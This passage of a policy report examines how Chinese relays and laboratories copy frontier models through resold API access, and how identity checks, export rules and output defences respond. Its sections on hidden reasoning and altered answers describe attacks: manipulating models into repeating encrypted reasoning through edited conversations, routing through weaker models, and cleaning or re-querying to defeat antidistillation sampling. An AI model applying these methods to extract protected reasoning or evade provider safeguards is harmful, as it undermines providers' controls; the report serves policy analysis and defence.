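Atlantic Council researchers, drawing on earlier work on the spyware trade, argue that controls that target only named companies and countries already lag behind this market. They want rules that also cover subsidiaries and resellers. Such rules would work better against larger intermediaries, which have contracts and bank accounts to lose, than against a reseller in Haidian who buys accounts from strangers.

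### Stored conversations as training data

Every prompt and answer passes through the relay's server, and the operator can keep a copy. Qian reports that several Chinese developers have said publicly that cheap access is mainly a way to attract customers, and that the profit comes from selling their conversations. This would help explain prices so low that even shared subscriptions cannot easily account for them. In May, Qian could not verify that relays were systematically selling conversations or identify the buyers, but did find collections of Claude's reasoning, of unclear origin, on a public website.

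Anthropic described a specific case on 10 September in its threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to Ahn, Anthropic accused SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, of buying records of users' conversations with Claude from a data vendor and training on them. The users had reached Claude through relay services, whose operators stored and sold the conversations. If Anthropic is right, such sales happen, but its account of one buyer doesn't show how common they are or what a conversation costs.

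A laboratory that buys these records never has to query Claude, so limits on accounts do not affect it and classifiers have no coordinated series of prompts to find. The prompts come from programmers working on real problems, and the conversations often include the surrounding code and some sign of whether the answer worked. This saves the laboratory much of the expense of writing good prompts and checking the replies.

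As training material, the records are limited to the questions people happened to ask, which are probably skewed heavily towards programming, and some of the answers may come from a substitute model. A laboratory that wants Claude to grade a student model's new attempts in reinforcement learning also still needs live access. For imitation, though, old conversations may work nearly as well as new ones.

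Some developers have acted as both reseller and laboratory. According to Ahn, Anthropic alleged that MiniMax ran a relay through a separate company that did not disclose the connection, and that the relay sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Ahn discloses being MiniMax's business partner for entering the Korean market. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if Kimi had written them. Over ten days it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than six a day from each.

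### Beijing's response

Relays are also legally vulnerable in China. Chinese rules require AI services to register and pass a security assessment, and most relays have done neither. Qian found in May that small operators generally went unpunished, larger ones ran more risk, and the government had little interest in keeping Chinese developers away from American models.

On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, warned the public about relays. According to Everhem's *The Underground Pipeline Feeding China AI Growth*, the ministry cited data leaks, theft of login details and collection by foreign intelligence services. A Chinese engineer who pastes an employer's code into Claude through a relay exposes it to both the relay operator and an American company.

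The next known intervention concerned laboratories. According to Ahn, The Information reported in September that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had questioned all seven companies named in Anthropic's threat report before focusing on DeepSeek and Moonshot. Officials had visited both and interviewed staff, but had not decided on any punishment. Anthropic had alleged that the two companies, by forwarding customer requests, sent Chinese police data and street camera footage to its servers in the United States. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Ministry had defended distillation as a technique that companies everywhere use, and threatened to respond if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

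Ahn sees a conflict between the two positions. Distillation brings American capabilities into China, which the Commerce Ministry has no reason to stop, while relays and forwarding send Chinese data abroad. A government with both concerns might well keep officials and sensitive industries off relays and let everyone else use them.

There is little sign that Chinese enforcement has shrunk the market. Three weeks after the ministry's warning, Lenhard recorded discounts of up to 97.8%, whereas a shortage of relays should have raised prices. Team Cymru's scans and The Information's visit to Haidian came later still, and Feldman's study described the trade in late November as growing. However, nobody has published counts from before and after June that use the same method, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. Closures would also be hard to attribute to enforcement. Four of the 17 relays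 that Zhang and colleagues identified had shut by the time they finished their paper, for unknown reasons, and an anonymous blogger, gogoduck912, describes a collapse among relays within a single week.

The Chinese government would be better placed than the US government to act against the resellers if it chose to. Many of them work and advertise in China and take payment through Chinese companies, whose records the Chinese authorities can demand.

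### Chip smuggling and access resale compared

American investigators have more evidence to examine when the contraband is hardware. The Cipher Brief describes Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston businessman who pleaded guilty in October 2025, along with his company, to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips to China. The scheme needed warehouses and falsified shipping records. Officials can seize a shipment, count the chips and check them against the paperwork.

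Investigators can also trace chips after delivery. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese procurement contracts to identify at least 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought for about $1.7 million (*AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). In September, C4ADS (2026) mapped shipping routes through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. These methods still miss a lot, and C4ADS found that restricted chips continue to reach China.

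The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each, so losing a crate of them is a serious loss for a smuggler. A reseller whose account is shut down may lose a few dollars and has no stock to seize. Investigators can count relay servers and trace customers' cryptocurrency payments, but the US government cannot see payments in yuan. Stored conversations are even harder to trace, because a smuggled chip has to cross a border, while a relay operator in Beijing can sell a year of Claude's answers to a laboratory in the same city.

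## Identity checks on customers: Claude's passport requirement and the US cloud rule

Resellers can quickly replace a closed account because a new one usually takes little more than an email address, a phone number and a payment card. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which the provider establishes who is behind an account, should make accounts scarcer because each one then needs a real person or company. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such checks voluntarily. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The rule has not been finalized, and it would probably not cover an ordinary model API.

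### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. According to its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask when a user tries certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Anthropic describes these as "a few use cases", and the market research firm Forrester notes in *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* that the company has not specified which ones. A published list would help resellers avoid the triggers, but without one, nobody outside the company can tell how many accounts have had to pass a check.

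Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that a privacy policy in force since 8 July covers the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans, including the subscriptions that relays share among their customers.

The user needs a valid government-issued photo ID and a phone with a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. Passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries qualify, but photocopies, scans and digital IDs do not. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

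A contractor, Persona Identities, runs the checks and holds the images of documents and faces. Anthropic sets how long Persona keeps them but does not give the period on its help page. Anthropic staff can view the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but the company does not copy the images to its own systems. It also promises not to train models on them.

A passport shows nationality, but Anthropic's rules depend on where a user lives and who owns a company. Anthropic kept those criteria when it updated its policy on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Some users said Anthropic closed their accounts after they verified with Chinese passports, while others said they kept their access. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported similar complaints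 from people who had used Russian documents. These reports come from the users themselves, and Anthropic may have had other grounds for some of the bans.

Nationality is only a rough guide to whether the person using an account is eligible. A Chinese engineer living in Canada may be an eligible customer. An Indonesian who passes the check can then give someone in Beijing access to the account. In June 2026, two months after the checks began, Anthropic still could not sort its users by nationality because it did not have that information for most of them.

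OpenAI began checking identities a year earlier. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes a process that gave organisations access to advanced models after someone showed an ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may require business verification, identity verification or both before a customer can use certain products or models. A business gives its officially recorded legal name and address, and information about its activities or intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may check these details against company or tax registers and screen the business for risk.

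One person can verify only one account or organisation with OpenAI, and further attempts may lead to a block. This is the most troublesome rule for resellers, because they need a thousand people to verify a thousand accounts. Anthropic's help page lists no such limit. However, OpenAI is more lenient with customers who fail its check, because they keep whatever access they already had. The check therefore protects the newest models, but a copier can keep querying older ones.

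### Forged documents and paid stand-ins

By November 2026 sellers in China were discussing two ways to meet the new demand for verified accounts: using forged documents and paying people to pass the check under their own names. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* ("Claude's passport control has spawned a strange business"), found participants in Chinese-language forums debating services that generate identity documents with AI. Participants complained about the quality of the images and warned that the operators might be collecting customers' photographs.

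The evidence about stand-ins comes from anecdotes and advertisements. In a viral post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, a user claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra to offer villagers cash for completing the check. Nobody has independently confirmed that any such deal went through. But HK01, a Hong Kong news outlet, found advertisements for accounts registered to Indonesians at 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $50 to $340), depending on the subscription plan. The sellers gave no guarantee against a later ban.

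Part of that price covers the plan itself. If the most expensive accounts included a month of Anthropic's $200 plan, about $140 was left to pay the stand-in and cover the seller's work and profit.

Persona reported rejecting more than 27 million fraudulent selfies across all its clients in the first half of 2026. According to Antipov, 86.2% of the cases involved presenting a fake image or other imitation to the camera, and 76.5% of the attempts did not use AI-generated pictures. The figures show that crude fakes are common and that Persona catches many of them, but not how many get through. They also would not include paid stand-ins who present their own genuine passports. A provider can detect a stand-in only from later activity on the account. In September Persona introduced a service that re-examines suspicious checks after they are complete, but it is not known whether Anthropic uses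 it.

The effect on the resale market is hard to measure because nobody has published what comparable accounts cost before April. Two months after the checks began, relays were still selling access at discounts of more than 90%, and in October IANS reported that the market had expanded rapidly. The checks may have been easy to defeat, or Anthropic may have applied them to too few accounts to reduce the supply. HK01's advertisements at least suggest that sellers see a market for accounts that have already passed the checks. They are little evidence of the effect of the updated policy of 12 November, which had been in force for only two weeks when Antipov's article appeared.

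### What copying would cost under a cap

Even an identity check that people can pass for money raises the cost of copying a model, and it raises it more if the provider also limits how much each account can query. The number of accounts needed is again the exchanges wanted (*E*) divided by the daily cap (*c*) times the days available (*d*), so at a price of *p* each they cost

C = p × E / (c × d)

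Anthropic attributed roughly 13 million exchanges to MiniMax. To collect that many in 60 days under a cap of 50 a day per account, a copier would need 13,000,000 / (50 × 60), or about 4,300 accounts. The total cost depends on the price of each account. Two of the prices below are assumptions, and the other two are the ends of the range that HK01 found.

| Price of one account | Basis | Cost of the accounts |
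|---|---|---|
| $20 | Assumption | $87,000 |
| $50 | Lowest advertised price, 350 yuan | $217,000 |
| $343 | Highest advertised price, 2,400 yuan | $1.5 million |
| $500 | Assumption | $2.2 million |

The advertised prices are only a rough guide to what a laboratory would pay. They are for single consumer accounts and partly cover usage. A laboratory ordering thousands of accounts might get a discount, or it might push the price up as sellers ran short of willing people.

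None of these sums would stop a well-funded developer. $2.2 million buys only about 70 restricted chips at the roughly $30,000 apiece that Chinese universities and institutes have paid. But these sums hold only if every account survives the whole 60 days. If the provider closes each account after ten days on average, the copier has to buy 26,000 over the campaign to keep about 4,300 open at any time. They would cost $1.3 million at $50 each and $13 million at $500. Detection, caps and identity checks therefore multiply one another's effect, and closing accounts quickly imposes very little cost if anyone can open another.

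Caps can also undo the benefit of a check. A limit of 50 exchanges a day is too low for a programmer using a coding agent, so a provider might well apply it only to unverified accounts and allow verified ones 1,000. The copier would then need only about 217 verified accounts. At $500 each, they would cost $108,000, not much more than 4,300 unverified accounts would cost at $20 each. Verified customers are also less likely to attract attention. If passing the check earns a much higher cap, the provider has to watch verified accounts about as closely as the others.

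The most important number is the price of a verified account, which depends on how many people will sell their identity and how soon the provider notices. So far, providers have decided for themselves how thoroughly to check for sold identities.

### The cloud proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department's proposal covers infrastructure as a service, the rental of servers, storage and networks. It grew out of concern about hackers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes foreign attackers who rent American servers for espionage or theft and quickly switch to new ones, sometimes through foreign resellers who may keep no customer records. A January 2021 executive order required the department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added duties concerning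 foreign resellers and the training of large models.

Under the proposal, each American provider would write a customer identification programme. The provider would collect every customer's name, postal and email addresses, phone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would then verify foreign customers' identities, using documents or other evidence, well enough to form a reasonable belief about who they were. BIS left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome. Providers would keep the records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account.

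Foreign resellers would have to meet the same standard, and a provider that received evidence that a reseller was not meeting it would have 30 days to end the relationship. Providers would also have to report to the department any transaction they knew could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. Every year they would certify their programmes and state how often they had been unable to verify a foreign customer. Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties.

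When the department asked for comments on an early outline of the rule in 2021, most of the companies and groups that replied expected substantial costs, and some argued that malicious actors were skilled enough to avoid identity verification altogether.

Comments on the full proposal closed in April 2024, and the rule has stalled since. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The rule was still unfinished in May 2026, according to *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by VOVE ID, which sells identity verification. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, so the department would need another legal basis for the duties on resellers and training runs.

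Identity checks have meanwhile become a legal requirement for some users of chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made them a condition of certain export licences. The recipient must screen out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant must list any remote users with headquarters or a parent company in China or seven other countries. The bureau's November interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership. It amends the export regulations but does not finalise the cloud proposal, which would sit in a separate part of the Commerce Department's rules.

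### Whether a model API counts as infrastructure

Even if the department finished the cloud rule, it would probably not apply to a company that only sells answers from a model. To count as infrastructure as a service under the proposal, a product must provide processing, storage, networks or other fundamental computing resources, and must let the customer "deploy and run software that is not predefined". Claude probably doesn't meet the second condition, because its customers send text to software that Anthropic chose and installed, whereas someone who rents a server can install any program on it.

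The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, reads the definition as covering cloud providers and resellers of their computing capacity. VOVE ID reads it much more broadly, to include model APIs, at least where foreign customers use substantial computing power. It quotes the condition about software but does not explain how an API would meet it. The company stands to gain customers if its broad reading is right.

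The broad reading still has some support. BIS called its definition expansive and thought it would capture content delivery networks, proxy services and the servers that look up internet addresses. Customers of those services do not install much software either. BIS also included "managed" products, where the provider looks after part of the system. Commenters disagreed in 2021 about whether the definition should cover companies that offer only finished software over the internet, and BIS asked in the proposal for more views on which services to include.

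Some AI services are closer than a plain API to the server rental that the US cloud rule covers. A provider that lets customers run their own code in a rented workspace alongside the model offers something like a small server. A large cloud company that sells both servers and access to Claude would have to identify a foreign customer who rented a server, and would then know who was querying Claude from the same account. But both cases depend on extra services that a copier who wants only the model's answers does not need.

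The duty to report training runs would miss distillation for a related reason. BIS defines training as any process by which a model learns from data through the use of computing power, and Claude is not learning when a laboratory queries it. The laboratory trains its own model on the answers later, possibly on its own chips in China, where no American cloud company is involved. The duty also applies only to companies that already count as infrastructure providers, even if selling the answers is arguably a transaction that "could allow" the laboratory to train a model.

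### How banks identify their customers

Mayer Brown (2024), another law firm, likened the proposed identification programme to those that banks have long run. API providers have adopted the passport check that banks start with, but mostly not the steps that follow it.

A bank that opens an account for a company must identify the company's beneficial owners, the individuals who ultimately own or control it. The cloud proposal uses the same concept and defines a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25% of it. For its check, Anthropic lists the company's name, address and registration number, plus the ID of the person who completes it. None of these items identifies the company's owners, although Anthropic's terms exclude firms more than half owned from China. OpenAI may ask for further documents and consult official registers, but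 many company registers do not record ultimate owners.

Banks also monitor customers after opening their accounts. They know roughly what a customer's business should look like, so they will question a small bakery that suddenly moves millions abroad. Model providers monitor traffic too, as Anthropic's detection of the February campaigns shows, but they seldom know what to expect from a customer. OpenAI's question about intended use is a start, because a provider that records the stated purpose could notice when an account's traffic doesn't match it. For example, an account opened for a hotel's booking assistant should not be sending thousands of programming problems with requests for detailed reasoning.

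American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department, which can combine reports from institutions that never see each other's records. Combining reports this way would be useful against distillation because a reseller may hold a few hundred accounts with each of several providers. Anthropic shares technical indicators voluntarily and chooses what to pass on. The cloud proposal was also weaker than banking law on reporting, since BIS only asked for comments on whether providers should have to submit signs of malicious activity.

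Liability may be the largest difference. A bank that neglects its checks can face heavy fines even if it never meant to help a criminal. An API provider that accepts a fraudulent customer breaks no identification law, because none applies to it, and it may earn money from the account until it notices the fraud. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop its rivals from copying Claude, but a reseller with a legitimate contract or a smaller developer short of revenue may not care as much. The cloud proposal would have changed this for infrastructure providers by making it a violation in itself to fail to create a programme or file a certification.

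Banking also shows the limits of identity rules. Criminals pay "money mules" to open accounts in the mules' own names, much as Claude sellers reportedly pay villagers in Indonesia. These mules pass the identity check, and banks often catch them later through unusual payments and information from other banks. Bank-style rules for APIs would raise the price of a verified account mainly by getting accounts closed sooner. The rules would also be expensive and would burden many people who have nothing to do with distillation.

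### Foreign clouds, aggregators and shell companies

The cloud proposal would apply only to American providers and, through them, to their foreign resellers. It expressly excludes the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Some commenters warned in 2021 that strict measures would push foreign customers to clouds based abroad. This gap matters more for training the student model than for access to a closed model, because a laboratory can rent chips from any data centre willing to accept it as a customer, while Anthropic decides which clouds may offer Claude.

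The November chip rule covers chip rentals. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China and Russia must now identify their end users. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Fine-tuning a student model on purchased answers can take far fewer chips, so a laboratory could do that part of the work below the threshold. A bill that has passed the House would extend export controls to remote access more generally.

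Aggregators, legitimate businesses that resell many companies' models through one connection, leave another gap. If an aggregator removes information about its users before forwarding their prompts, the model provider sees one large customer with very varied traffic. Checking the passport of the aggregator's director does not show which laboratory sent a particular prompt.

The cloud proposal's treatment of foreign resellers offers a model for this. A provider could require every aggregator to identify its own customers, attach a stable code to each one's requests, and close a customer's account when the provider reports a problem. The provider could then cap each customer's use and look for patterns in it without learning anyone's name. It would have to trust the aggregator's checks or audit them. An aggregator with a valuable contract has a reason to cooperate, but a relay that depends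 on hiding its customers would have to make up the codes.

Shell companies in permitted countries are harder to deal with because their documents can be genuine. A company registered in Singapore has a legal name, address and registration number that match the official register, even if it is acting for someone else. Asking who owns the company helps, but a nominee can hold shares on another person's behalf, and the person who directs the company need not appear in any document.

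American shell companies would have an additional advantage under the cloud proposal. Providers would collect the same basic details from American customers as from foreign ones, but would not have to verify them unless a foreign beneficial owner joined the account or somebody resold the access abroad, which the provider would first have to discover. A Delaware company fronting for a foreign laboratory could leave the laboratory's name off the form and so avoid the full check required of a legitimate start-up in Nairobi.

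## Changing what the API returns: hidden reasoning and altered answers

A laboratory can pass an identity check by using a shell company with genuine documents, then query the model like any other customer. Providers have therefore also tried to make answers less useful as training material, no matter who requests them. They can hide the model's reasoning, hide the probability of each word, mark the text so that copying can be detected, or alter the text itself.

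### Hidden reasoning

OpenAI shows customers only summaries of the reasoning of its o-series models, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 4, according to Libon and colleagues. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists extracting full reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation.

A summary describes the approach a model took but leaves out most of the intermediate steps that a student would learn to imitate. OpenAI tested the difference by training student models on coding and defensive security tasks. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that students given the exact traces outperformed those given high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. However, researchers have trained models to write plausible reasoning from a final answer and a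 summary, and students trained on these reconstructions improved.

Hiding the reasoning is harder on an API than in a chat window. Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so Anthropic sends it to the customer in an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's software cannot read but sends back with the next message. The customer can edit the earlier conversation, and Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that such edits could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that most providers had not tied encrypted reasoning to the session that produced it, which left it open to recovery.

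OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that was already exploiting weaknesses of this kind and had begun by the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into repeating their protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

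Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

One of these methods, preserved thinking, stops customers from changing the conversation around a thinking block. The API checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything differs. A developer with a good reason to edit the conversation can have the block removed instead, and Claude then continues without seeing its earlier reasoning.

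The rule covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation among them. The exemption presumably makes an old account more valuable to a reseller than a new one, at least for those four models.

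Anthropic also restricts moving a session, or the reasoning in it, from a more advanced model to a less capable one with weaker safeguards. Otherwise, a copier could search the models still on sale, including older ones, for the most compliant and use it to reveal the newest model's reasoning.

A further check on Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 lets Claude read a thinking block only when the request comes from the account that created it or a linked account. Resellers replace closed accounts within a day, but a distiller can't use the replacement to continue from the closed account's encrypted reasoning.

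Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", a reduction of 90 to 99%. This figure covers only reasoning, which is part of what distillers collect. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so a distiller who had switched to a method it doesn't recognise would appear to have stopped.

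These measures don't change Claude's visible output. Prompts like DeepSeek's, which had Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, get that reasoning without using a thinking block, and Anthropic relies on classifiers to catch them. Code, tool calls and grades also remain visible, and MiniMax's campaign mostly targeted code and tool use.

OpenAI reported its own results on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its internal tests, according to O'Shei, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 500 tries per success instead of about two. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now ties reasoning to the messages before it, but OpenAI's API automatically drops the reasoning when somebody edits those messages.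 OpenAI also checks whether the model has copied its reasoning into the instructions it sends to outside tools. The 0.2% rate covers only attacks that OpenAI had thought to test, and a determined copier will try others.

### Withheld probabilities

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it chooses one. Suppose it gives "therefore" 60%, "so" 30% and "but" 1%. A student model that sees only the text learns that "therefore" came next, while one that also sees the probabilities learns that "so" would have done nearly as well and "but" would have been a mistake.

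Libon and colleagues note that few deployed models still return these figures. A provider could return distorted figures instead, but *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a copier who saves enough examples can train a model to reverse a fixed distortion.

Withholding probabilities takes little effort and does not change the answer, but some customers used them to judge the model's confidence. An insurer sorting claims could send every classification below 80% to a member of staff. Without the probabilities, it has to estimate confidence less directly, by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, or by asking the model how sure it is.

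### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark does not make an answer any worse as training material. It makes the copying easier to detect afterwards. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the provider makes tokens from one half slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If a text of *T* tokens contains *G* of them, the excess over chance, in standard deviations, is

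z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A 1,000-token text with 560 tokens from the favoured half gives z ≈ 3.8. Unmarked text would score that high less than once in 10,000 times.

A fingerprint is a mark placed in a model's answers that is designed to survive training and show up in the student. To look for distillation, the provider asks the suspected student ordinary questions and tests whether its answers lean the same way as the marked ones. The mark fades if the copier rewrites the answers or mixes them with a lot of other text, so the provider may need a large sample of the student's writing to find it. A weak trace is also ambiguous, because people publish Claude's answers online and a developer that collects web pages will pick some of them up without ever opening an account. Even a clear match helps only if someone can penalise the developer.

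### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues wanted providers to be able to show full reasoning without giving so much away. Their method changes how the teacher chooses each token, so that the text stays close to what the teacher would have written anyway but is worse for a student to learn from. The teacher draws its next token from

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1/Z) · exp( log p(· | x₁:ₜ; θ_T) / τ + λ · Δ̂(· | x₁:ₜ) )

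Here *x*₁:ₜ is the prompt and everything written so far, *x*ₜ₊₁ is the next token, and *θ*_T is the teacher's weights, so *p*(· | *x*₁:ₜ; *θ*_T) is the teacher's probability for each candidate token. The temperature *τ* controls how random the choice is, and near zero the teacher almost always picks the most probable token. The score Δ̂ estimates how much each candidate would harm a student that trained on it. The multiplier *λ* sets the weight of that score, and *λ* = 0 gives ordinary sampling. *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

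To calculate the score, the provider needs a student to test on. It cannot know which model a copier will train, so it uses a stand-in, the proxy student, with weights *θ*_P. It picks some tasks to protect, such as maths problems, and measures the proxy's error on them, ℓ(*θ*_P). The gradient *g* = ∇ℓ(*θ*_P) is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases this error fastest. The provider then makes two copies of the proxy, one moved slightly along *g* and so a little worse at maths, the other moved the opposite way and so a little better. The score compares them:

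Δ̂(· | x₁:ₜ) = [ log p(· | x₁:ₜ; θ_P + εg) − log p(· | x₁:ₜ; θ_P − εg) ] / 2ε

where *ε* is the size of the move. A token scores high when the worse copy finds it more likely than the better copy does, because learning to predict that token pushes a student towards the worse copy.

A direct calculation would mean training the proxy on each candidate token and retesting it every time, which would be far too slow with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Savani and colleagues show that, for very small steps, comparing the two copies gives the same result as the direct calculation, up to a constant factor. The provider therefore has to calculate *g* only once, and then runs two small models alongside the teacher.

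Suppose, using invented numbers, that the teacher gives one token a probability of 50%, another 40% and all others a combined 10%, and that *τ* = 1. If the weighted score *λ*Δ̂ is −0.3 for the first token, +0.3 for the second and zero for the rest, the adjusted probabilities are about 37%, 53% and 10%. The teacher now chooses the second token, which was already nearly as likely as the first, slightly more than half the time. A token with an original probability of one in 10,000 would remain rare even with a score several times as high, so the teacher seldom writes nonsense unless *λ* is large.

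The experiments used a seven-billion-parameter teacher from DeepSeek, a proxy from Alibaba's Qwen family and a student from Meta's Llama family, so the proxy and the student were quite different models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the approximate results were:

| How the teacher chose its tokens | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 72% | 52% |
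| Higher temperature | 68% | 52% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 68% | 40% |

Raising the sampling temperature alone lowered the teacher's accuracy by four points and did not affect the student's. When antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by the same amount, the student's fell by 12 points. On school maths problems, the teacher could use antidistillation sampling and still get about 70% right, while a student trained on its traces did worse than if it had not trained on them. Raising the temperature alone had that effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

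The teacher's error rate on MMLU rose from 28% to 32%, so customers would get about one-seventh more wrong answers, which is a large loss for a company that sells accuracy. Stronger protection reduces the teacher's accuracy further. Libon and colleagues estimate that lowering the student's maths accuracy by 40% also lowers the teacher's by about 20%.

### How well altered answers hold up

Savani and colleagues tested their method against a copier who asks each question once and trains on every answer. Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, repeated the experiment with more capable copiers. Their threat model sets separate limits on the copier's API calls and prompts. It also covers the interface, including what callers may send besides the prompt, what the provider does to the output before returning it, and whether the API returns anything besides text.

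They used the same models and the same 5,231 maths problems, and allowed the copier between one and four queries per problem on average. They focused on five strengths of the defence at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems, since a provider could hardly sell a model that did worse.

Simple cleaning of the collected text, which needed no extra queries, brought the student back above its untrained level at all five strengths. With twice as many queries as problems, the student recovered almost all its lost accuracy at the three lowest strengths. Some APIs let the caller write the opening of the model's reply. With that feature, the student gained about five more percentage points and, with more queries, came close to full recovery at every strength. DeepSeek's API offers the feature, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

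Part of the weakness may be unavoidable. The more often altered answers are wrong, the more repeat queries the provider has to accept from honest customers. A copier can then ask just as often without standing out. Libon and colleagues calculated how many queries a customer would need to get correct answers from the altered teacher, and gave the copier the same number. At the stronger settings, this was enough for a near-complete recovery.

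The defence still raises the copier's costs somewhat. A copier that has to ask everything twice needs about 8,700 accounts instead of 4,300 to collect 13 million exchanges in 60 days under a cap of 50 a day per account. At $50 each, those accounts cost $433,000. A copier trying to make up for a tenfold loss of reasoning through volume alone would need 43,000 accounts, at a cost of $2.2 million. On these assumptions, withholding the reasoning raises the copier's costs considerably more than altering it does.

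The ETH study tested one defence on small models and school maths, where a copier can easily tell a wrong answer from a right one. Cleaning up altered answers to open-ended work, such as the design of a large program, would be harder. But Libon and colleagues were not looking for the strongest attack. They also cite concurrent work in which such defences harmed a student model that gave more weight to the most instructive traces much less than earlier tests had suggested.

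Reinforcement learning may also undo the damage to the student, as *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes. Its experiments on antidistillation sampling altered the teacher's traces at three strengths and trained a student with both distillation and reinforcement learning. Chinese laboratories generally follow imitation with reinforcement learning, so a defence that only worsens the student's starting point may delay them with little effect on the finished model. But the student in these experiments, with half a billion parameters, was far smaller than anything they would release.

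Other teams have tried to avoid making the API worse for customers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the teacher's reasoning after it is generated, without changing how the teacher chooses tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best rewriting method cut the student's accuracy to about 10%, close to random guessing, and raised the teacher's accuracy by as much as 34.7%. A cruder version that swapped 30 tokens per trace had little effect. The best method does better than antidistillation sampling at both weakening the student and preserving the teacher's accuracy, but it assumes that the copier trains on the traces as they arrive, an assumption that Libon and colleagues showed to be too generous.

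A copier who notices the alteration can discard the affected text or switch to another teacher model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore changes only a few influential parts of each trace and tries to keep the rest coherent. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) adds that even an accurate teacher may produce traces too unnatural for its customers to use, so tests should measure fluency as well as accuracy.

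Libon and colleagues worry most that officials and companies will treat an altered output as proof that a model is protected. If a regulator accepted such a defence as compliance with an access rule, a small change to the API could make the defence useless without anyone noticing.

### What customers lose

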